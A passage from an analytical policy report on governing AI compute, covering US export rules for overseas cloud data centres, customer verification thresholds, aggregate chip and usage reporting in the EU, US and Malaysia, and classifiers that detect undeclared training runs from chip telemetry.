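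To show that it lacks such knowledge, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that those checks must cover direct or indirect ownership and control of any customer, as well as the location of its ultimate parent. Our firm's answer would have to include the investor in Shenzhen with a 30 per cent share. Her share alone wouldn't place the firm's ultimate parent in China, but it would raise questions about who controls the holding company.

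If a data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. This shifts the burden of proof, so a shell company can no longer benefit from withholding information. However, an honest operator may also withhold information because it promised its customers confidentiality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that existing contracts may not give operators the information they now need, especially about their customers' customers.

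The presumption seems defensible for new shipments, because an operator can question its customers and rewrite its contracts before it buys more chips. It is harsher on a centre in the middle of a long contract. An operator that already served such companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue serving them. WilmerHale explains that if a centre takes on such customers later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips and requires a licence even though the chips have not moved. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) notes that suppliers must warn buyers of this.

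The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States, because they haven't been exported. An American cloud company would need a licence to let a Chinese customer use 1,000 H100s in Johor, but this rule wouldn't require one if the chips were in Virginia. Justice Abella's argument about tolerated gaps applies here. If the aim is to keep barred companies away from American chips, it is odd to leave out a country that has so many of them. The government could answer that the danger is smaller in Virginia because American courts and police can reach a data centre there. But that answer would be stronger if the Virginia provider had to know who its customer was.

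The rule also exempts systems that only make recommendations, such as software that ranks products for an online shop, if the exporter files a report. This exemption narrows the rule sensibly, but it depends on what the customer runs, which ownership papers cannot show. A cluster used to rank videos could also train a language model at other times of day.

A separate destination rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to five countries, including Malaysia. It exempts American-owned recipients in exchange for monthly reports, which fall under aggregate usage reporting.

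### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, as an article in the National Law Review (2026) calculates, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

Reaching the threshold takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 B300s. Because the threshold is based on processing power, the number of chips needed to reach it falls automatically as chips get faster.

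TPP measures capacity at a given moment, and the rule sets no minimum period, so a company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold while one that rents 700 for three years does not. The count also seems to combine all barred companies at one site. Four Chinese start-ups with 200 H100s each would together exceed the limit, as would two data centres with 400 each if the operator runs them as a single pool.

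A smaller centre may still be regulated, because BIS now reads a 2023 rule as covering any data centre where a barred company uses more than half of the compute. If a Chinese firm rented 300 of a centre's 400 H100s, the 2023 rule would cover the centre even though it is far below 12 million TPP.

Yet 758 H100s are of little use for training a frontier model. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second, and 40 per cent of that is a good rate for real training. The cluster would then perform

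758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second,

and the run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or more than ten years. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,500 H100s, some 43 times the threshold.

| Threshold | What it counts | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Capacity provided to barred companies | 758, for any length of time |
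| AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never enforced | Chips shipped to one customer in a year without a licence | About 1,700 |
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute used to train one model | About 3,250 for 90 days |
| Egan and Heim's starting point, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute used by one customer | About 6,500 for 90 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute used to train one model | About 32,500 for 90 days |

(The last three rows assume 40 per cent of peak speed.)

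A low threshold makes sense for barred customers because the government wants to deny them compute for any advanced purpose, including running models that others have trained. With 758 H100s, a customer could serve many users, adapt an existing model, or train a smaller one. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a barred company could rent our firm's 5,000 H100s for a year and a half without crossing it.

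The same threshold is far too low for finding frontier training. At the 2023 price of $5.60 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $700,000 a week, which a drug company, a film studio or a well-funded start-up can pay. Most customers of that size will never train a frontier model, so a regulator who received all their names would have to search for the few who might. A high threshold reduces that search and keeps smaller customers' names from being reported.

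The November rule restricts only companies tied to the listed countries, but a data centre has to check the ownership of all its customers to find them.

### Shell companies, split accounts and resale

A barred customer can rent cloud compute through a company that has no visible connection to it. Providers can counter this by tracing ownership, but only if ownership registries are accurate. Egan and Heim had some hope that a US rule requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury from January 2024 would help. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the owners of an American shell company are now harder to identify than Egan and Heim expected.

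A customer can also divide a large job among several accounts or providers so that each part stays below the threshold. The equivalent in banking is called structuring. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began to split their deposits to avoid the reports, and Congress eventually made that a crime. One provider can often recognise a single customer behind several accounts, since it already looks for people who evade its terms of service. Providers would have to share information to recognise a customer who uses several of them. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. Competing providers would also need assurance that antitrust law allows them to share this information.

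Training a large model is technically difficult to split because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best in one tightly connected cluster. Running a finished model (inference) is much easier to split. A threshold is therefore harder to evade for training than for inference, which is another reason a single number can't serve both goals.

The November rule applies to the real user even when a reseller stands between that user and the provider. Holland & Knight report that it also covers a customer from an unlisted country if the customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The provider therefore has to know who its customers do business with as well as who owns them. That duty will be hard to apply evenly, because a provider can ask a reseller for a list of clients but has few ways to check whether the list is complete.

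Any estimate of how often such checks would catch a determined customer is a guess, because the November rule has been in force for only a few weeks. Banking has the longest record with similar checks, and the results are mixed. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the banks' duty to report, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. By 2022, financial companies in the United States were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on compliance with rules against financial crime, but that figure does not show what share of money launderers evaded the checks.

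Very few customers rent thousands of chips, so an enforcement team could investigate many of them individually, as Egan and Heim suggest. This is an advantage over banking, where no regulator could visit every account holder, but it disappears if the rule covers every small server.

### Whether Commerce has the authority

Export law gives BIS power over goods, software and technology, but not over services such as renting out compute. BIS said so in guidance it has now set aside. The November rule avoids this limit by attaching the licence to the chips. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", which is fair for new shipments, because American export law has long made a seller's licence depend on what the seller knows about the end use.

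BIS had asked Congress for clearer powers. The Remote Access Security Act would let it regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items over the internet, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post on a data-centre company's blog. It had not become law by 18 November 2026. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the statute, and doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

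An agency may ask for a law merely to remove doubt, so the request doesn't settle the matter. But the government's case is weaker for chips that a foreign data centre already owns. If the centre signs up a new customer, no chip changes hands or moves, and calling this a "transfer" stretches the word. WilmerHale also notes that the 90-day clause doesn't identify which prohibition the required licence would lift.

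BIS also says that the 2023 rule always covered a barred company that was the main remote user of a data centre. It invites companies that violated the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such claims about past arrangements "contestable". The National Law Review article compares the reading to a conjuring trick, since companies had rented out compute believing it was lawful. A company can't adjust its conduct to a reading that it learns about three years later, so applying the reading to past rentals can't prevent them and can only expose companies to penalties.

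A statute would help establish legal authority, and Congress could also use it to limit who sees the customer files, how long companies keep them and what else the government may do with them. An export rule leaves those limits largely to the agency.

### Intrusion profiles

The table compares the broad version, modelled on the 2024 proposal, with Egan and Heim's high threshold and the rule now in force.

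| Dimension | All foreign cloud customers | Very large customers only | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Uninvolved parties covered | High | Low | Middle |
| Detail and continuity | Middle | Low to middle | Low to middle |
| Who holds the record | Low to middle | Low to middle | Middle |
| Ease of reuse | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Security weakness | Middle | Low to middle | Low to middle |
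| Can stop lawful activity | Middle | Middle | Middle to high |

The high-threshold version has better (lower) ratings than the broad version on three dimensions and is no worse on the others. The largest difference is in the number of uninvolved people affected. Under the broad version, every cloud company would build up files of identity and payment data, mostly about customers with no connection to AI or hacking.

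The November rule rates worse than the high threshold on who holds the record, because information about a data centre's customers can pass to its chip supplier and from there to BIS. The supplier may want that information for commercial reasons. A milder version would let an independent auditor examine the files and certify to the supplier that no barred company uses more than the permitted amount, so the supplier would not need the customers' names. The rating in the last row is higher because a centre that does not get a licence in time may have to cut off a customer whose job is already running.

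### How much each version could achieve

In another invented example, suppose barred companies plan 100 large rentals. The November rule covers 70 of them, because the other 30 would use data centres in the United States or chips outside American control. A fifth of the 70 switch to those uncovered options, which leaves 56. Ownership checks identify the renter as barred in half of these, or 28, and the provider refuses nine in ten of those, so the rule stops about 25 rentals.

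Verification does well in the last step because a provider that recognises a barred customer can refuse the order, whereas a location check usually shows that a chip has already gone. The weak step is recognising the customer. If good shell companies reduce the recognition rate from half to a fifth, the rule stops only 10 of the 100.

Removing the threshold would do little for this goal, because small rentals account for a small part of the compute that barred companies want. It might even do harm if staff had to process 50,000 small customers instead of studying 50 large ones in depth.

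The comparison changes when the goal is to trace harmful use. A hacker may need only a few ordinary servers, so the milder version, with its threshold set for frontier training, would miss nearly all attacks. Suppose it covers 2 attacks in 100, which means it can trace at most 2. The broad version covers all 100. If 30 attackers move elsewhere and the provider holds a true identity for a fifth of the remaining 70, the police have 14 cases to pursue. If they act on half, the broad version leads to 7. The milder version can't achieve even that modest gain, so a government that cares about tracing attacks has to argue that this goal justifies keeping files on so many innocent customers.

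Customer verification can reveal who is behind an undeclared frontier training run only if the run uses rented compute. Google, Meta and xAI train on their own chips, with no outside provider to verify them. If 40 of 100 undeclared runs would use rented compute, even perfect verification could identify the customers behind at most 40. Egan and Heim leave open whether large companies should keep similar records of their internal use. Such a company has no customer to identify, so it could tell the government only how much compute it has and how it uses it.

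## Aggregate usage reporting

Under aggregate usage reporting, companies tell the government how much compute they have or use, without naming customers or describing jobs. The requirement can also cover chips that companies such as Google and Meta use for their own training, where there is no customer to verify. This is a modest request, but some governments lack even these totals. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

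### What a report can contain

Suppose the provider in our example has 40,000 H100s, including the 5,000 it rents to our firm. For a 90-day quarter, it could report its installed chips, its electricity use and the total chip-hours its customers used. That total might be 69 million out of a possible 86 million, and would include our firm's 10.8 million without identifying it separately.

The provider could also break down use by customers' region or industry. *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49 per cent of new business. A provider could report such a share without naming anyone, but it would first have to know who owns its customers. Breakdowns need care because, if our firm is the provider's only software customer, the total for software would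 show our firm's usage even without its name.

Someone also has to decide who counts which chips. In a colocation data centre, customers install their own machines in a building that another company runs. The operator knows the electricity bill but perhaps not the number of chips. Chips are counted twice if the operator and the owner both report them, or missed if each relies on the other to report.

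How often companies should report depends on what the government wants to find. One count a year is enough to follow the growth of a country's capacity. But The Vanguard USA reports that, according to Johari, some parties rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. A year-end count would miss chips that arrive in February and leave in May.

### Checking totals against sales and electricity

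A government can compare the chips that operators report with the number that ought to be there:

expected chips = chips at the start + imports − exports − scrapped chips.

Suppose a country starts the year with 200,000 chips, imports 120,000, exports 15,000 and scraps 5,000. It should end with 300,000. If operators report 260,000, then 40,000 are unaccounted for. Smugglers may have taken them, or they may be in warehouses or at sites too small to report. In Malaysia, only 55 of 117 approved data-centre projects had begun operating by November 2026, so many chips could be in storage until their buildings are ready. A national total doesn't show where the missing chips are, so the government also needs figures for each site, which it can keep confidential.

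The import figure should come from someone other than the operators, such as customs or the chip designers. Malaysia has asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. To find a gap, it would need only the number of chips shipped each quarter. It would need the companies' names for its further aim, which Bloomberg describes as monitoring whether equipment is later moved elsewhere.

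Electricity records are useful because the utility keeps its own, but they give only an imprecise estimate of the number of chips. At full load, an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.28 kilowatts. If the chips average 50 to 90 per cent of that, and cooling and other equipment add 10 to 50 per cent, a site that draws 10 megawatts could hold from 5,800 to 14,200 H100s. The range is wider if the government doesn't know which chips the site uses. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* makes this objection to Malaysia's plan and adds that the lack of physical audits could undermine it.

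Electricity use can still reveal a large false claim. If the operator of that site claims to be running 40,000 H100s, at least 25,800 of them must be idle, switched off or gone. A smuggler could run heaters to make up the missing 18 megawatts. That would cost about $16 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than the nearly $1 billion the chips would be worth at the price in the Russian deal. But an inspector would notice the heaters.

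### The EU scheme

The most developed scheme of this kind is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which serves the EU's energy-efficiency law rather than AI policy. It applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, equivalent to about 390 H100s. Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024, then again by 15 May 2025 and every year after that.

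Each filing gives the site's name, owner, operator and municipality, along with its floor area, energy, water, waste heat, storage, server capacity and data traffic. Operators do not have to count AI chips. They rate their servers with a general performance benchmark, so the Commission can know that a site has 8 megawatts of equipment but not whether it trains language models or processes bank payments.

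The Commission and the member state concerned must keep each site's filing confidential, and the public sees only national and EU totals and averages. However, the underlying directive requires operators to publish much of the same information themselves, except for trade secrets. Colocation operators may gather figures from their customers through an anonymous internal system.

In the first year, operators could omit several indicators, including total energy consumption, for technical reasons if they explained why. Totals may therefore leave out some sites that reported on time. The scheme's review, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, has an annex on data quality and the number of valid data points for each indicator, and recommends improvements to the reporting. The European Commission (2026) has since drafted a labelling scheme for data centres.

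### The American designs

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed much more detailed reports from far fewer companies. The rule would have covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second over very fast links. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have reported every quarter and included their plans for the next six months. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. Our firm has a twentieth as many, and its training run is far below the threshold, so it would have had nothing to file.

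Developers above the thresholds would have had to report their development activities, the security measures around them and the ownership of the model weights, according to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. These could cover any activities or risks that raised national security concerns (Baker Botts, 2024). Such filings are not aggregate reports, because they name the developer and describe its projects. But BIS would have learned of a large run before it began, whereas a quarterly total might reach the regulator after a 90-day run had ended.

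Locke Lord (2024) notes that BIS would have treated the filings as confidential. The proposal was based on the 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked.

The rule of November 2026 requires monthly reports for a narrower purpose. An exporter that files them under the new section 743.10 doesn't need the rule's licence to send chips to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The supplier of our provider in Malaysia can therefore ship 5,000 H100s and report them if the provider belongs to an American company, but has to wait for a licence if it belongs to a Malaysian one.

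Lawyers disagree about who has to file. Morrison Foerster says the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must report, but Katten says the recipients must. Reporting by recipients could be more intrusive, because a recipient knows how it uses the chips, while an exporter knows only what it shipped. In either case, BIS would struggle to confirm that a recipient qualifies unless the report named it, so these reports are closer to a register of deliveries than to a total. They are still less restrictive than the licence they replace, because a company that only has to report can ship without waiting for approval. The rule is too new to have produced useful results.

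### Malaysia's plan

Malaysia is trying to find out what AI compute it has while under pressure from the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing.

Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes a law under which applicants would disclose their operators, locations and numbers of AI chips. The government expects to present a data-centre bill in 2027, and Johari has said the disclosure duty will cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). That limit spares operators with ordinary hardware, but it weakens the electricity check, because if a site runs controlled and uncontrolled chips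 on the same meter, its power use won't match the number of chips it declares.

Johari also wants to use the new disclosure duties to collect information about customers, especially those based in China. This would turn aggregate reporting into a form of customer verification. The analyst Royce Tan told the newspaper that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the chips. He would start with a secure, confidential way of identifying the affected sites.

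| Design | Who files | How often | What triggers a report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scheme | Data-centre operator | Yearly | 500 kW of computing equipment | In force |
| US proposal, 2024 | AI developer or cluster owner | Quarterly | A run above 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster of about 101,000 H100s | Proposed; underlying order revoked |
| US rule, 2026 | Exporter, on most readings | Monthly | Covered chips sent to American-owned recipients in five countries | In force |
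| Malaysia's plan | Data-centre operator | Ongoing | Chips under US export controls | Bill expected in 2027 |

### How a total can expose a company

A published total protects a company only if enough others contribute to it. Suppose one region has two large providers, with 90,000 and 60,000 chips, and a few small ones with 6,000 between them. The government publishes the total of 156,000. The second-largest provider subtracts its own 60,000 and learns that its main rival has at most 96,000, which is within 7 per cent of the actual number. If the region had only the two large providers, it would learn the exact number.

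Statistical offices have long dealt with this problem. They commonly withhold a figure if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest one's share too closely, for instance to within 10 per cent. They then have to withhold a second region's figure as well, or anyone could calculate the missing one by subtracting the other regions from the national total.

The EU's protection is weaker. The EU publishes averages for a type or size of data centre only if the group contains at least three sites, but all three may belong to the same company. The minimum also doesn't apply to national totals. If a member state has only two reporting sites, run by different companies, each company could work out the other's energy and water use by subtracting its own from the total.

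Frequent publication adds to the risk. If only one provider opened a data centre in March, the change in the total from February to March shows roughly how large that data centre is.

### Why random noise does not solve it

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one contributor's data will barely affect what anyone can learn from a published statistic. Including or omitting that data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter and smaller values give more privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

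The usual method for a total is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values exponentially rarer. Its scale is

b = (the most that one contributor can add to the total) ÷ ε.

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 chips and the largest provider holds 300,000 of them. To hide that provider's whole contribution at ε = 1, the government needs noise with a scale of b = 300,000, which is also the average size of the error. The chance of an error larger than x is e^(−x/b), so the published total would fall between about 100,000 and 1.9 million 95 per cent of the time, and would be negative about 2 per cent of the time.

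The government could reduce the average error to 10,000 chips, or 1 per cent of the total, by raising ε to 30. But e³⁰ is about ten trillion, so the guarantee would be meaningless. Choosing a different kind of noise wouldn't help, because a statistic that barely changes when the largest provider is removed can't also be an accurate count of the country's chips.

Noise works much better for protecting customers. If no customer uses more than 5,000 chips, as our firm does, a noise scale of 5,000 is enough, and 95 per cent of published totals would be within 15,000 of the truth. Repeated releases weaken the protection because their privacy parameters add up. For twelve monthly totals to stay within ε = 1 for the year, each would need noise twelve times as large, which is a good reason to publish once a year.

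### Coarser figures, delay and confidential filing

The government can make published figures less revealing by rounding them or merging regions. Rounding the total to the nearest 100,000 chips would have prevented the provider with 60,000 chips from telling whether its rival had 90,000 or 120,000. Rounded figures can still reveal information about a company when a total moves from one band to the next, but competitors would usually learn little.

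Delaying publication makes the figures less useful to competitors, because compute grows quickly and a company's capacity two years ago is a poor guide to its capacity now. The government can still receive the exact figures immediately and publish them later.

Confidential filing does the most to keep figures from competitors, but it leaves a central file that someone could steal or leak. Cryptography can make that file unnecessary. Each provider splits its figure into random-looking parts and gives them to several independent organisations, which can compute the total without any of them seeing an individual provider's figure. The government then can't check a suspicious entry against a site's electricity bill. That may be acceptable for a rough national total, but a government looking for missing chips needs the individual filings.

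### What totals can and cannot show

Accurate totals show how fast capacity is growing and whether it matches sales. They can also show that a country has too few chips to complete a run of a given size in a given time. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s, so a country with 20,000 would need nearly five months even if it used every chip.

Aggregate usage reports reveal almost nothing about who is training what. Our firm's 10.8 million chip-hours could come from one large training run or from a thousand small customers using finished models to answer questions. Even a sudden rise in use could come from either a new training run or a popular chatbot. To tell these apart, a government has to look at signals from individual jobs.

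### Intrusion profile and risk reduction

The first column below assumes that each provider reports its installed chips and chip-hours quarterly to one regulator, which publishes a rounded national total once a year.

| Dimension | Quarterly provider totals | EU scheme | US proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Low | Low | Middle to high |
| Uninvolved parties covered | Low | Low to middle | Low |
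| Detail and continuity | Low to middle | Low | Middle |
| Who holds the record | Middle | Middle to high | Middle |
| Ease of reuse | Low to middle | Low to middle | Middle |
| Security weakness | Low to middle | Low to middle | Middle |
| Can stop lawful activity | Low | Low | Low |

The EU scheme covers many data centres that have nothing to do with AI, and both the Commission and national authorities hold the filings. The American proposal would have affected very few companies but revealed much more about each, including how they protect their most valuable secrets.

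If the goal is to learn how much compute exists, reporting should be judged by the error in the total. Suppose the government wants to be within 10 per cent, and the true number is 1,000,000 chips. If small exempt sites hold 3 per cent and companies that fail to file hold 5 per cent, the reported total is 920,000, which is within the target. If a hidden cluster held another 50,000 of these chips, the error would rise to 13 per cent. Reporting can therefore work well among companies with little reason to lie, but much less well if a government or a large developer wants to conceal its capacity.

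Usage totals alone do little to stop diversion. In the earlier example, 56 of the 100 planned diversions remained within reach of an export rule. If officials found one in ten of those through gaps in the totals, and acted effectively on a quarter of their findings, they would stop about one. The filings would be more useful for choosing which sites to inspect. If they helped inspectors find a third of the 56 diversions, rather than the 15 per cent found through random visits, and officials again acted effectively on a quarter of the findings, the government would stop about 5 of the 100 instead of 2.

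## Workload classification

Workload classification measures how chips behave while a job runs to estimate whether the job is training or inference. Regulators can't get this information from the registry, the customer file or the national total, but collecting it risks revealing more of the customer's secrets than those measures do.

### From signals to a label

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what cloud companies can already see, partly by interviewing six of them. The table applies the paper's categories to our firm.

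| Kind of signal | What it might show | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 5,000 H100s for 90 days | Yes |
| Cluster | About 6.4 megawatts of power, regular bursts of traffic between chips, little traffic with the internet | Yes |
| Server | Chips and memory in steady, heavy use | Some do |
| Content | Code, training text and the model | No |

Customers can hardly falsify billing data. They can change a job's power use or traffic, but usually only by making it run more slowly.

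A classifier turns these signals into a label in several steps.

1. The provider records the signals for a short window, such as 30 seconds.
2. Software reduces the recording to a few numbers called features, such as average power and how regularly the traffic repeats. Training repeats nearly the same step thousands of times, which gives its signals a rhythm.
3. The classifier compares the features with those of jobs whose type its designers knew. Many researchers use a random forest, a set of decision trees that each vote for a label.
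4. The votes give a confidence score. If 388 of 400 trees vote for training, the score is 0.97.
5. If the score is above a chosen threshold and the customer has not declared a training run, a person reviews the case and asks the customer about it.

A lower threshold catches more hidden runs but sends more innocent customers to review.

Heim and colleagues distinguish classification from detailed workload verification. Classification identifies which stage of a model's life a job belongs to: design, training, enhancement (refining a trained model) or deployment. Combined with an estimate of the compute used, this is enough to spot a large training run. Detailed verification covers questions such as which data a developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. To answer them, a provider has to read the customer's code and data or get the customer to prove the answer some other way.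 For example, the 2023 executive order had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a provider can't distinguish DNA data from English text by measuring power use.

### Experiments without disguise

Computing centres developed workload classifiers to run their machines more efficiently, not to police users. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to tell 26 neural-network designs apart. They ran and labelled 3,430 jobs and took one-minute samples from seven sensors on each chip, which measured power, temperature, memory and how busy the chip was. Their best random forest was right 93 per cent of the time on samples from the middle of a job, but only about 83 per cent on samples from the start, perhaps because different jobs load their data similarly.

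All of those jobs trained models and nobody tried to disguise them, so the result doesn't show whether sensor readings can distinguish training from inference, or whether they can identify a workload that a customer is trying to hide. Still, a minute of readings can reveal a lot about the design of a customer's model.

Network traffic can be just as revealing. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system that has diagnosed slow jobs on a commercial training platform since October 2024. It groups chips that exchange traffic into jobs, then uses the size and timing of the bursts to infer how each customer has divided its model among the chips. The developers report 100 per cent accuracy on both tasks from one minute of traffic, though they were assessing their own system, on a platform built for training. Even so, the system lets the provider recover settings that customers normally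 keep private, without asking them.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the largest test of whether a classifier can tell training from other workloads, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, covering training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they read nine counters built into every chip. Their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, catching 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of the rest. It also worked almost perfectly on undisguised jobs on a type of chip it had not been trained on, so a regulator might not need a new classifier for every product. A more detailed profiling tool that they discuss adds 12 to 53 times a job's normal running time.

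### Customers who hide

A customer with an undeclared run has a strong incentive to disguise it. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise and refitted the classifier after each round. A regulator can't know every disguise in advance, so the fair test uses disguises the classifier wasn't fitted to. On these, average accuracy was 92.2 per cent. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

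Disguises that spread training over several chips worked much worse, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of them. This is encouraging because large runs need many chips, but the biggest machines in the test had eight chips and our firm uses 5,000.

Detection should also hold up fairly well for a physical reason. Training a model requires processing each piece of text and then working backwards to calculate how to adjust the model's weights. Together, these steps take about three times as much computation as processing the text alone. A developer can't avoid the extra work, but can spread it out or hide it among other tasks.

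These results assume that nobody has falsified the counter readings. A cloud customer controls its own software but not the provider's machines, so the provider can usually trust the readings from those machines. A company that trains on its own chips could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that monitoring such companies would need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software.

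Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around a chip's power cables instead of using the counters. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, using five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 running models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had seen only the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may work less well against new ones.

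An inspector would have to install and protect such sensors, probably with a continuous presence on site. This is a lot to ask of a commercial data centre, but less unusual in a treaty between rivals.

### Checking a declaration

A verifier can learn what the customer's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and raise an alarm when the chip does anything else. A disguised training run must then resemble the declared work, which is harder than just looking unlike training.

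Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested workload classification on 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from one H200. The detector was fitted only to inference and idle time. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The model had only 168 million parameters, and the simulated operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The method also depends on the reference recording. If the recording leaves out some of the declared work, the detector may give constant false alarms, which at least alert the verifier to a problem. If the recording is contaminated, the detector can miss training without any warning, so someone independent has to supervise the recording. Someone also has to update it whenever the customer's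 legitimate work changes, which may be every week in a busy AI company.

A verifier could instead pick past answers from the declared work at random and recompute them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern inference software gives exactly the same output when a verifier knows all the relevant settings. The verifier would also need the model and the inputs, which makes this method much more intrusive than a current sensor unless the recomputation happens somewhere sealed.

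### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference. In each cycle, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, and Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, note that developers use the same software for it as for serving the public. Writing the answers took 49 to 58 per cent of the time per cycle in their own measurements, and about 70 to over 90 per cent in others they cite.

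In one task in *RollPacker* (2025), writing answers took 71 per cent of the time, scoring them 7 per cent and training 22 per cent. If our firm's job had followed that pattern, with all the chips moving through the stages together, about 7.7 million of its 10.8 million chip-hours would have looked like inference and only 2.4 million like training. A regulator that counted only the training hours would badly underestimate the compute used in the run. Regulators who base a rule on training compute therefore have to specify whether the compute used to write answers counts.

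Developers can also unintentionally confuse a classifier by how they arrange their chips. *ReFlow* (2026) notes that recent systems increasingly generate answers on one set of chips while training on another, which leaves many chips in a training job doing no training. A classifier that labels each chip separately could mistake this arrangement for a large chatbot service next to a small training job. *CTRL* (2026) instead runs both kinds of work side by side on every chip.

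It makes sense to classify the activity of the whole cluster over several hours. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate answers need new weights after each update, while a public chatbot can run on the same weights for weeks. Regular transfers of a whole model might therefore reveal that the cluster is training a model. The detection experiments of 2026 concentrated on ordinary training and fine-tuning, so it is still unclear how well this would work.

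*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for oversight. If a trained model becomes much more capable when it uses more compute on each answer, some of the danger will come from jobs that even a perfect classifier would label as inference.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose providers run 100,000 jobs in a year, not counting the training runs that customers have declared, and 20 of those jobs are large undeclared training runs. The classifier catches 95 per cent of the undeclared runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other jobs. It therefore gives 19 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones (99,980 × 0.01), so less than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct.

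This is the base-rate problem. If p is the share of jobs that are undeclared runs, s the share of those that the classifier catches and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The easiest remedy is to raise p by classifying fewer jobs. Most jobs use far too little compute to be a large training run, and the provider can rule them out from billing records. If a size filter leaves 500 jobs, including all 20 undeclared runs, p rises to 4%.

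| | All jobs | After the size filter |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs classified | 100,000 | 500 |
| True alarms | 19 | 19 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 5 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 1.9% | 80% |

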